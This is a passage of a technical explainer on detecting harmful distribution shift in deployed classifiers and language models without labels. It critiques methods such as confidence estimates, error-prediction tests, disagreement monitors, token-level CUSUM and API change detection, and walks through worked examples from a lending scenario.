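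Garg and colleagues propose another estimate, average thresholded confidence. It sets a threshold on labelled data so that the share of confidences above it equals the accuracy. For a model with 91% accuracy, 9% of confidences lie below the threshold. If 14% of new confidences lie below it, the estimated accuracy is 86%. In their tests on image and text data, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. In the tests by Kivimäki and colleagues, it did worse than mean confidence. With calibrated scores, its average error was 4.9 points for the straight boundary and 12.6 for the circular one, compared with 1.3 and 4.2 for mean confidence. A few models with coarse or nearly constant confidences account for much of that difference. Two of the four researchers in the Kivimäki study work for NannyML, a company whose monitoring software uses a version of mean confidence, though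 the four state clearly that no such estimate is reliable under concept drift.

### Predicting the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, by Amoukou and colleagues, uses a second model to predict where the first one makes large errors. The test works as follows:

1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict the first model's error on each input.
2. On other labelled data, choose two cut-offs. A true error above $q$ counts as high, and the test flags an input if its predicted error is above $\hat q$. A grid search picks the pair that catches the largest share of high errors while keeping the share of flagged inputs with low errors below a limit, such as 20%.
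3. In service, track the share $F_t$ of all inputs so far that the test has flagged.
4. Subtract $b$, the share of calibration inputs that the test flags despite their low error. What remains is a cautious estimate of the share of inputs with high errors.
5. Subtract a margin $w$ for sampling error. Part of it comes from a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at all times at once and so limits the lifetime false alarm probability.
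6. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the calibration share of high errors, $c$, by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$F_t - b - w > c + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose 10% of the calibration inputs have high errors. The test flags 9% of all calibration inputs, made up of 7.5 points with high errors and 1.5 points without. In service, the flagged share rises to 14%. The estimated share of high errors is then $14 - 1.5 = 12.5\%$. This is 2.5 points above 10%, so with a margin of 3 points and no tolerance, the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

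The estimate omits unflagged high errors, while $c$ includes them, which makes the test insensitive. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which replaces $c$ with $a$, the share of calibration inputs that are both flagged and high-error. In the example, $a$ is 7.5% and the excess is 5 points, so the alarm goes off. But $a + b$ is the flagged share in calibration, so this version only tests whether the flagged share has risen since then. It can raise an alarm when high errors move from unflagged inputs to flagged ones, even if the total share of high errors hasn't changed.

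To limit false alarms, both versions assume that, at every point in service, the average share of inputs that are flagged but have low errors is no higher than in calibration. The lender's newcomers would violate this assumption if the second model predicted large errors for them, because they look risky and the model is usually right about them. In the experiments, the assumption held for about half of the shifts. When it failed, the excess was often below 0.01, but with no tolerance and enough data, even a small excess can eventually cause an alarm. A tolerance at least as large as the excess would prevent this, but the user can't measure the excess without the answers.

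In the main experiment, which used four tabular data sets, Amoukou and colleagues removed most of a subgroup from the training data, such as houses with a high value of one feature, and brought it back during monitoring. For comparison, they ran a test that tracks the mean of the predicted errors. Power is the share of harmful shifts detected, and the false discovery proportion is the share of alarms raised on shifts that weren't harmful.

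| Data | Test | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subgroups | Cut-off | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Removed subgroups | Mean | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| US census | Cut-off | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| US census | Mean | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The cut-off test did well even though the second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, because the test only requires most high errors to be ranked above most low ones.

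The comparison on removed subgroups is less one-sided than it looks, because each test had its own definition of harm. A shift counted as harmful if the same kind of test, given the true errors, raised an alarm. That made about 41% of the 7,273 shifts harmful for the cut-off test but only 17% for the mean test. When fewer shifts are harmful, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the test raises an alarm on the same share of harmless shifts. If the averages in the table apply to all the shifts pooled, the cut-off test raised an alarm on about 7% of the harmless shifts and the mean test on about 9%.

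The census data contain natural shifts. Each model was trained to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, using data from one state in 2014, and then received data from other states and years. The cut-off test raised very few false alarms but missed just over half of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. When the test detected a shift, it did so after about 430 observations on average.

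### Disagreement between models

Another approach asks whether other models that fit the original data equally well still agree with the deployed one. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, call their version D3M. It has three steps:

1. Train a network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible outputs for each input, so that sampling from it gives alternative predictions.
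2. Draw many batches of normal data. For each batch, sample several sets of alternative predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's average prediction.
3. In service, calculate the same maximum for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

If the most contrary set usually disagrees on at most 6 of 50 inputs, a batch with 10 disagreements would raise an alarm. About one normal batch in ten would also raise an alarm if the limit is set at the 90th percentile.

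With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 69% of harmful shifts in heart disease records, 74% in a new version of a photograph collection, and 99% in tissue slides from another hospital. With batches of 10, it detected 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did about as well or better with batches of 50, but it needs the original training data and trains a new model for each batch.

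All three shifts were harmful, so they don't test whether D3M ignores harmless ones. Hospital records provided a better test. A model that predicts death within 14 days, trained on data from before 2018, lost little or no performance in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then tested it on data that included other age groups, its performance clearly dropped and D3M detected the shift.

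Still, disagreement doesn't prove that the deployed model is wrong. Amoukou and colleagues describe a classifier that remains perfect after its inputs move to a different region. Because the training data barely constrain predictions in that region, another model can fit the data just as well and give different answers there. In their own comparison on health survey data, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts with 3,500 inputs, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their cut-off test caught 67%, and 2% of its alarms were false.

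The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule for the correct answers hasn't changed. If the model has become less accurate, that rule is itself an alternative that fits the old data and disagrees with the model more on the new data, so a loss of accuracy does imply greater disagreement. To show the reverse, that greater disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, a lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and $\epsilon$ is the model's original error. But disagreement between two fixed models is a single event, so its probability can't rise by more than $\kappa$. No real shift can meet the lemma's condition, and the lemma therefore never justifies inferring lost accuracy from disagreement.

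D3M can also miss harmful shifts at any batch size when some alternative disagrees more than it used to but the maximum disagreement over all alternatives hasn't risen. The researchers recommend deploying a more accurate model, which leaves less room for disagreement on normal data.

A monitor can also require two signals at once. In their work on tabular foundation models, *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues describe a detector that raises an alarm only if one statistic indicates a shift and another indicates harm. The second condition can only remove alarms, so benign alarms can't be more frequent than with the first test alone. But once the data have shifted, nothing limits how often benign alarms occur. The detector also misses harm that occurs without a detected shift. Nguyen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare because their theory links changes in the features to confused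 predictions, but that link doesn't hold under concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Adding a few correct answers

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct answers with many guesses. At each step, the monitor receives some labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. A labelling model, which can be the deployed model itself, guesses the answer for all of them. In the simplest version, the estimated error is

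$$\hat R = \underbrace{\text{error against guesses}}_{\text{unlabelled inputs}} + \underbrace{\text{true error} - \text{error against guesses}}_{\text{labelled inputs}}.$$

Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the guesses on 10% of 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, it disagrees with the guesses on 9% but is wrong on 14%. The estimated error rate is $10 + 14 - 9 = 15\%$. On average, the two terms that use guesses cancel, so bad guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. The method also uses past data to set how much weight the guesses get. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error so far exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance.

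Because this method observes some true errors, it can detect concept drift even when the inputs stay the same. Its limit on false alarms requires the labelled inputs at each step to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, but requires no assumption about the labelling model.

In the experiments, each step had one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. As noise in photographs gradually increased, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. A monitor that used both kinds of input raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled inputs did so at about step 800, so the unlabelled data cut the delay by about a fifth. A monitor that used no labels hadn't raised an alarm by the end of the test. On a question-answering task, the unlabelled data cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220. These tests allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm,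 which is rather loose.

Like some other monitors, both this method and the cut-off test average over their whole history, so a long good record delays the alarm. If the lender's error jumped from 9% to 18% after a year, the average would take about 104 more days to exceed a tolerance of two points, even if the monitor measured every error exactly.

### What each method has to assume

| Method | Answers needed in service | Assumption | Change at the lender that breaks it |
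|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | None | The model is calibrated on the new inputs | Rents rise, or newcomers look riskier than they are |
| Cut-off test | None | Flagged inputs with low errors are no more common than in calibration | Newcomers look riskier than they are |
| D3M | None | The rule for correct answers is unchanged, and disagreement rises only where the model gets worse | Rents rise, or other models disagree about newcomers whom the lender's model judges correctly |
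| Prediction-powered monitoring | Some at every step | The labelled inputs are representative | Early outcomes come mostly from defaulters |

The rent increase doesn't break the cut-off test's assumption. More of the flagged applicants default, so fewer of the flags are wrong and the limit on false alarms still holds. But the test misses the damage because it flags no more applicants than before.

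Representative labels are hard for the lender to get. A borrower can default in the second month, but the lender can't confirm full repayment until the loan ends. The known outcomes of recent loans are therefore nearly all defaults, and using them as labels would make the model look far worse than it is. The lender could wait until every loan in a group has ended, but with one-year loans, the labels would describe people who applied a year ago.

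## What changes when the monitored model generates text?

A classifier gives one answer per input. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a new probability distribution before each token, so a 500-token reply comes with 500 distributions. Monitoring can therefore work on two time scales. Within a reply, an alarm can interrupt the model before it finishes a bad answer. Across a deployment, each reply supplies one score, and an alarm means that replies in general have changed.

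The two kinds of monitor also need different false alarm limits. Suppose the lender adds an assistant that writes 2,000 replies a day to applicants' questions. A token monitor that restarts with each reply and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones would interrupt about 100 a day. A deployment monitor runs for months, so its owner would set an average run length instead.

### Which scores are available

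The entropy of each token's distribution and the log-probability of the chosen token are the most direct scores. A deployment monitor can average them over a reply, but the average depends on the reply's length. If entropy is typically 0.6 for the first 100 tokens and 0.3 afterwards, a reply of 200 tokens averages 0.45 and one of 1,000 tokens averages 0.33. If applicants started asking for longer explanations, the average entropy would fall even if the model's certainty at each point in the reply stayed the same.

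Many users can't compute these scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) tested 710 model endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 23% returned log-probabilities, and they did so for at most the 20 most likely tokens, which isn't enough to compute entropy exactly.

A monitor can estimate uncertainty without the model's probabilities by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how often they match. Sampling five answers uses about five times as many tokens as sampling one, but a service that drew four extra samples for 1% of its prompts would use only about 4% more tokens overall. However, this method scores a model as completely certain if it gives the same wrong answer all five times.

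Embedding-based scores turn a whole text into a vector and measure its distance from earlier texts. They can cover prompts, replies or both. Like a classifier's out-of-distribution scores, they measure how unfamiliar a text is, which is not quite the same as how uncertain the model is.

### Tokens and turns are not independent

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a difficult passage tends to produce a run of uncertain tokens. Averaging over overlapping windows adds more dependence.

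Conversations have the same problem on a larger scale. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, all of which can influence the next prompt. This influence makes it hard to justify exchangeability, which bets on ranks require.

Suppose the lender charts the assistant's daily mean score, each conversation has ten replies, and any two replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times what it would be for independent replies, so 1,000 replies estimate the mean about as precisely as 270 independent ones. If the lender assumes independence and sets a lower limit three standard errors below the expected mean, the limit is actually only about 1.6 standard errors below it. The lender would get a false alarm about every 17 days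 instead of once in two years. Charting one score per conversation would remove this source of dependence, but not the dependence between conversations with the same applicant.

### Monitoring a reply while the model writes it

In July 2026, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, examined a monitor that adds up the following quantity for each token $w_t$:

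$$D_t = \log p(w_t) + H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the distribution from which the model draws the token. Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.325, so $D_t$ is 0.22 if the model picks the first and −1.98 if it picks the second. The average is $0.9 \times 0.22 - 0.1 \times 1.98 = 0$.

The average is zero for any distribution the model samples from, whether the model is writing a correct proof, a wrong proof or the same sentence forever. The sum therefore tests whether the model samples from its own probabilities, which it always does.

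Entropy alone can't distinguish a model stuck in a loop from one that is confidently making progress. A looping model gives almost all the probability to the next word of the loop, so its entropy is near zero and a high-entropy alarm can't go off. A low-entropy alarm would catch the loop, but it would also go off during normal progress, such as when the model copies an equation from the line above.

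Ettifouri and colleagues tested the $D_t$ monitor on synthetic token streams, 100 of each kind. It raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and 42% of the confident loops. The researchers attribute the detected loops to chance, and the false alarms probably come from repeated checks against a limit designed for a single check. Healthy streams set off the monitor more often than loops did, so an alarm is evidence against a loop. If one stream in ten were a loop and the rest were healthy, only about 7% of the alarms would come from loops.

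Their replacement adds a direct measure of repetition:

$$a_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t).$$

Here $r_t$ measures how much of the recent text is repeated phrases, and $u_t$ measures jumps in entropy. A CUSUM adds up $\log(1 + \lambda(a_t - \mu_0))$, where $\mu_0$ is the baseline and $\lambda$ is the bet size. This monitor raised no alarms on healthy streams and detected every loop, including those that followed a period of rising uncertainty.

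That result only shows that the mechanism works, because the researchers built the streams to differ in repetition. The monitor also raised no alarms on streams with high entropy and no repetition, which the researchers count as correct behaviour. But entropy contributes at most 0.3 to the score, so with the baseline of 0.41 calibrated on real text, the monitor couldn't have raised an alarm on those streams. A user who wants a warning about a confused model would need a different score.

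The results on real text were much weaker. The researchers gave 100 grade-school maths problems to a small reasoning model, in its normal form and in a version compressed to 4 bits. They first guessed a baseline of 0.15, but healthy solutions averaged 0.23, so the monitor raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of solutions. When they raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile for healthy solutions, the monitor caught 46% of the compressed model's bad solutions, and 61% of its alarms were correct.

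About 20% of good solutions still set off the alarm, although the target was 5%. Ville's inequality doesn't apply to a CUSUM, because a CUSUM restarts every time it returns to zero, and a baseline that suits healthy tokens on average can be too low in a repetitive but correct passage. The researchers also didn't keep calibration and test solutions strictly separate, so the rate on new problems could be higher.

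Loops were rare, and the more common failure was that the model never finished. Of the compressed model's wrong solutions, 49% reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 6% of the correct ones. Since the model's accuracy was 63%, about 83% of the unfinished solutions were wrong. Flagging unfinished solutions would therefore have found about as many failures as the monitor did, with fewer false alarms, but only after the model had used up all its tokens.

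### Thresholds that don't transfer

In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, the same team (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) then scored 64-token windows, starting a new one every 32 tokens. They compared each window only with windows from the same part of earlier solutions, because scores change as a solution progresses. If 9 of 199 reference windows score at least as high as the new one, its tail probability is $(1+9)/(199+1) = 0.05$. Small tail probabilities raise the CUSUM and large ones lower it.

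On MATH-500, a collection of maths problems, a threshold of 11.4 gave false alarms on 3 of 62 healthy solutions. After recalibration on Omni-MATH, a harder collection, the monitor needed a threshold of 47.7 for a similar false alarm rate, 14 of 299.

Both thresholds are far higher than they would need to be if the bets were fair. A typical MATH-500 solution has fewer than 140 windows, so with fair bets the chance of a false alarm would be at most $140/e^{11.4} \approx 0.16\%$ at a threshold of 11.4 and practically zero at 47.7. The observed rate was about 5% at both thresholds. Overlapping windows and dependent tokens probably explain much of the gap. The team doesn't claim a theoretical guarantee, and anyone using such a monitor should expect to recalibrate it for each kind of prompt.

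In this system, an alarm made the model go back and rewrite part of its solution. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and didn't improve on Omni-MATH. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy much more in the one MATH-500 run that tried it, to 70.0% from 55.2% for a single answer. This suggests that agreement between samples is very informative about correctness, at least for problems with short final answers.

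### Learning which change to look for

Across a deployment, text can change in tone, topic, length, accuracy and countless other ways, and a monitor with one fixed score will miss many of them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, published a method in October 2026 that learns the direction of the change while it monitors. For each new text, it does the following:

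1. Describe all past texts with numbers. These can be embeddings or answers to yes/no questions that a language model proposes, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.
2. Estimate when a change most likely happened.
3. Train a classifier $\hat f_t$ to tell the texts after that point from those before it.
4. Apply the classifier to the new text $X_t$ and to a set of calibration texts, and bet that the new text will score higher than their average.

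The total wealth follows the recursion for e-detectors, with the calibration average $\bar f_t$ in place of the unknown true mean:

$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})\,\big(1+\lambda\,[\hat f_t(X_t) - \bar f_t]\big).$$

If the classifier gives the new text 0.80 and the calibration texts average 0.50, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the factor is 1.15. The classifier can learn from any earlier text in the stream, but not from the new text or the calibration set. A classifier trained to label the calibration texts as "before" would score them too low, and the factor would then exceed 1 even for ordinary new texts.

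Zhou and colleagues call this an asymptotic e-detector because its guarantee on average run length (ARL) holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. In their simulations, 30 calibration texts were enough to keep the ARL at or above its target. With ten texts, the ARL fell short only at the highest target, 10,000.

A particular calibration set can perform worse than these averages suggest. In one simulation, the scores had a fixed distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the mean of 30 such scores is one standard error too low, a rough calculation with $\lambda = 0.5$ puts the ARL at about 110 instead of a target of 300. The effect should be smaller for a classifier that keeps changing, because its errors aren't all in the same direction. The method also needs normal data beyond the 30 calibration texts, because the first 30 to 75 texts of the stream, on which it places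 no bets, should be normal too.

The theory assumes that texts are independent, so replies from the same conversation would break it.

The researchers tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and notes from a clinical AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes. In the first two tests they created the change themselves, for example by raising the share of reviews that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. Monitors that learned the direction of the change generally detected it faster than those with a fixed direction. Even a fixed monitor aimed at a written description of the true change was slow on the reviews, apparently because the description didn't translate well into a direction in the embedding space.

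The scribe data came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered periods before and after the vendor updated its model in February 2026. Each observation was the set of edits that turned the AI's draft into the doctor's final note. All the learning monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones did. Embeddings worked better here than yes/no questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts.

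The update seems to have been an improvement. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%, and many rheumatologists said the notes had become better organised. By the definition used here, this was a benign alarm. The yes/no questions showed what had changed, which a wealth of 1,000 alone would not.

For the scribe test, the researchers drew streams repeatedly from 300 notes from before the update and 190 from after it, rather than monitoring a live deployment, so the streams share many notes. They measured false alarms only on the reviews and photographs, and only for the versions that didn't use a language model. They argue that the guarantee extends to the other versions because the language model only chooses the features.

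### When the model picks from a list

Many applications use a language model to choose from fixed options, such as the department that should handle a message. The model then works like a classifier, with one probability per option. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, monitored such models with three kinds of test:

- a CUSUM on a score such as maximum probability, entropy or the embedding's distance from reference inputs
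- a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on windows of 25 scores from a model that predicts errors
- a chi-square test that compares how often the model chose each option in the last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies

Each alarm level was set so that 5% of 200 simulated unchanged streams exceeded it. The test streams had 200 normal inputs followed by 200 from a changed source. The table gives the share of changes detected, first for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and then for one with 4 billion.

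| Test | New subject area | New classes | New class mix | Altered option list | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, maximum probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| CUSUM, entropy | 33%, 6% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 9%, 5% | 4%, 4% |
| CUSUM, embedding distance | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, predicted error | 97%, 99% | 100%, 96% | 0%, 0% | 31%, 33% | 3%, 7% |
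| Chi-square, chosen options | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

Only the counts of chosen options revealed a new class mix. Suppose a model sorts news into four topics that are usually equally common, and 35 of the last 50 articles are about sport, with five about each of the other topics. The chi-square statistic is 54, far above its 5% limit of 7.8 for a single test. But each article looks normal and the model's confidence is unchanged. If sport were harder to classify than the other topics, confidence would fall too, so confidence fails to reveal the new mix only when the classes are about equally difficult.

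Entropy did surprisingly badly. A likely reason is that Saeed and colleagues divide it by its maximum, which grows with the number of options. If a model splits its probability equally between two options, its normalised entropy is 1 when those are the only options, but 0.16 when there are 77, as in one of the new subject areas. The maximum probability is 0.5 in both cases.

The embedding test missed altered option lists because its embeddings cover only the input text and leave out the options.

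The false alarm rates reached 10%, above the 5% target. The researchers conclude that their simulated levels were somewhat optimistic, though chance may explain part of the excess. Even 5% is high for continuous use. If that rate applies to streams of 400 decisions, the ARL is about 7,800 decisions. At 1,000 decisions a day, each test would raise a false alarm about every eight days.

### Users, prompts or a new model?

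Xie lists several reasons why a language model's scores might change after deployment: users write different prompts, new groups of users arrive, the retrieved documents change, or the provider updates the model. If the lender's assistant becomes less certain in March, the lender may have started advertising to students, rewritten the assistant's instructions or received a different model from its supplier. The average score of the replies doesn't show which of these happened.

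Sending the same prompt repeatedly prevents changes in users' prompts from affecting the comparison. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first output token. They compared each day's average with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes, mostly in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details.

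The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's output. It looks for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely, so the model alternates unpredictably between them even at the setting that should always pick the most likely token. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. Three samples from a perfectly tied prompt all match by chance 25% of the time, but the chance of this happening on all five of five independent prompts is only about 0.1%.

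They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider had replaced a Mistral model with a completely different one, as its public changelog confirmed.

A fixed prompt is less sensitive to faults that affect only some requests. The same study cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks. At that rate, about four of 24 hourly test prompts would have reached a faulty server, and the daily average would have moved by about a sixth of the fault's full effect.

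The lender could run both kinds of monitor. If the scores of real conversations change while the fixed prompts give the same results, the cause is more likely a change in the applicants or their questions. The fixed prompts should pass through the whole assistant, including its instructions and document search, because prompts sent straight to the supplier's model would not reveal changes the lender made.

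A silent update can also affect the monitor. The yes/no version of the betting method uses a language model to answer questions about each text, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a provider may change that model without notice. Its answers could then shift even if the monitored texts hadn't changed, and the false alarm guarantee would no longer hold. The monitor's owner could check for this by regularly asking the same questions about a fixed set of old texts.

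## What should follow an alarm?

On day 10, the lender's CUSUM of daily mean entropy passed its limit. The scores have probably shifted, but the lender has to find out when the change began, what caused it and whether the model's decisions have got worse. Meanwhile, it must decide how far to trust the model.

### When did the change begin?

The upper sum had been climbing since day 4. If the change began then, the model had handled 2,800 applications under the new conditions by the end of day 10. An engineer who looks only at software releases from day 10 will probably miss the cause.

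Day 4 is Page's estimate, which Emura and Ho (2016) describe as the last zero of the chart (here day 3, so the change starts the day after). Watson and colleagues look for the lowest point of the running total of log-likelihood ratios, which gives the same day. Pignatiello and Samuel (2001) recommend a maximum likelihood estimate after a CUSUM or EWMA alarm. For normal scores with a known baseline and a shift of unknown size, that means choosing the first day $s$ that maximises

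$$\frac{(z_s + z_{s+1} + \dots + z_t)^2}{t-s+1}.$$

The result is 12.9 for day 4, 11.8 for day 3, 10.4 for day 5 and 10.1 for day 6. Day 4 has the highest result, but half the difference between two results is the difference in their log-likelihoods, so the likelihood for day 4 is only about 1.8 times that for day 3. The engineer should look at everything that happened between about day 3 and day 6.

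Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, turn such a range into a confidence set. They test every possible starting time and keep those that the data can't rule out. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the alarm came about 13 observations after the change, and the 90% sets contained 9 to 12 possible starting times on average. With a shift of half a standard deviation, they contained about 35. The 90% coverage applies only to alarms that follow a real change. A detector with a finite average run length (ARL) eventually raises a false alarm, and no set of past times can then contain the start of a change that hasn't happened.

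When drift is slow, the CUSUM's last zero is a misleading estimate of when the change began. If the mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per input, a noise-free CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ stays at zero for the first 500 inputs and raises an alarm after 600, so Page's estimate would be 500 inputs late. Perry and Pignatiello (2006) found that an estimator built for a linear trend does better when the change is linear.

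### Checking the data and the subgroups

Data faults are worth checking first because the checks are quick and require no labels. If the lender's median recorded income fell to a twelfth of its usual value on day 4, someone is probably sending monthly income in the annual field. The lender should also look for a jump in missing values, a table that has stopped refreshing, and new versions of the model or of the code that feeds it.

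The next step is to split the scores into groups. Suppose branch applications are normally 75% of the total and have a mean entropy of 0.330, while online applications average 0.410, for an overall mean of 0.350. From day 4 to day 10 the overall mean is about 0.364. If the shares haven't changed and the branch mean is still 0.330, the online mean must have risen to about 0.464, and the online form is what to check. But the overall mean would also be 0.364 if both group means had stayed the same and the online share had grown from 25% to 42%, which points to an advertising campaign or a closed branch.

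With 20 groups, chance alone will often make one look odd, so a limit of about three standard errors is safer than two.

### How many labels does a check need?

Scores alone can't establish that accuracy has fallen, so the strongest check is to get correct answers for a random sample of recent inputs. MD3 builds this check into the detector. Suppose accuracy was $p_0 = 0.90$ and the owner wants to know whether it has fallen to $p_1 = 0.85$. The number of labels is approximately

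$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring a fall when accuracy is still 90%, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a fall to 85%. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the normal quantiles are 1.645 and 1.282, and

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.300 + 1.282 \times 0.357}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 362.$$

The owner would declare a fall after 46 or more mistakes.

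| Accuracy falls from 90% to | $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 20\%$ | $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 10\%$ | $\alpha = 1\%$, $\beta = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,471 | 2,070 | 3,105 |
| 85% | 253 | 362 | 535 |
| 80% | 69 | 102 | 147 |

These figures apply when the old accuracy is known exactly. If the 90% was estimated from a labelled sample, the owner needs about 745 labels from each period.

Labelling one input at a time takes fewer labels on average. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, each mistake adds $\log(0.15/0.10) = 0.41$ to a sum and each correct answer subtracts 0.057. The owner declares a fall in accuracy if the sum reaches 2.9 and concludes that there was no fall if it reaches −2.3. With the same error rates, this takes roughly 200 labels on average if accuracy is either 90% or 85%.

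The sample has to come from after the change, which is one reason to estimate when the change began. If half of the 362 inputs predate a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, the sample's expected accuracy is 87.5%, and the chance of detecting the fall drops from 90% to about 50%. The sample must also be random, because a sample of the least confident predictions would have low accuracy even if nothing had changed.

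This works well when a person can tell the right answer by looking at the input, as with a misrouted message or a mislabelled photograph, but the lender can't do that with a loan application. It can ask underwriters to assess the sampled applications without seeing the model's decision, but they can only give a second opinion, not the actual outcome.

### Population change or pipeline fault?

Even a confirmed loss of accuracy does not identify the cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The same drop in recorded listening could occur because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a failed database join has filled their listening counts with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to leave than before.

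Their method reproduces each suspected change on old data whose answers are known. Suppose the lender's employment records have been missing for 40% of applicants since day 4, and the mix of applicants has changed too. The lender would:

1. Take old applications with known outcomes and delete employment records at the current rate, filling the gaps the way its pipeline does.
2. Weight the old applications so that their mix matches the current one, using only fields that the fault didn't touch.
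3. Run the model and score it against the known outcomes.
4. Restore the employment records and score it again.

Suppose accuracy is 91% on the old data, 89% with the new applicant mix alone, and 84% with both the new mix and the missing records. Repairing the records would then recover five of the seven lost points, and the other two come from the new applicants.

In one of the researchers' tests, weighting alone estimated the churn model's F1 score to within 0.01 when listening habits had changed, but was off by 0.16 after a failed join. Reproducing both kinds of change usually did best. On loan data with missing features, the average error in estimated accuracy was 6.7 points when assuming no change, 1.8 with weighting alone and 1.5 with both together, so the extra step helped only slightly. It helped more on the subscriber data, where the errors were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0 points respectively.

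The method also ranks repairs. In a twelve-week illustration with five simulated faults, a join failed for many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed payment mapping did far more damage. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left nearly doubled for reasons the tests didn't reproduce. It would also miss the effect of the lender's rent increase, because the old outcomes reflect the old rents. The method needs records of which joins failed and which code version ran, and the main experiments assumed that someone had already identified each fault.

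When another model, the judge, produces the scores, a change in the judge can also cause an alarm. Li uses the regraded answers to identify the cause. If the monitor on those answers raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterward, Li concludes that the judge changed. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt and allowed a wait of 300 items, this conclusion was right in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. With a wait of only 50 items, it was right in 91 of the HelpSteer2 runs. Finding that the judge changed doesn't rule out a problem with the system, though, since the system had also got worse in half of these runs.

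### Resets and new baselines

If the lender finds and repairs a fault, it should reset the chart's sum to zero and keep the old baseline. If it retrains the model, the scores come from a new source, so the chart needs a new calibration set.

If the lender finds nothing, it can test again on fresh data by restarting the sum at zero with the old baseline. If entropy hasn't changed, a chart with an ARL of 465 days has at most about a 3% chance of raising another alarm within two weeks. If entropy has risen by the 1.36 standard deviations seen so far, the next alarm should come in six or seven days.

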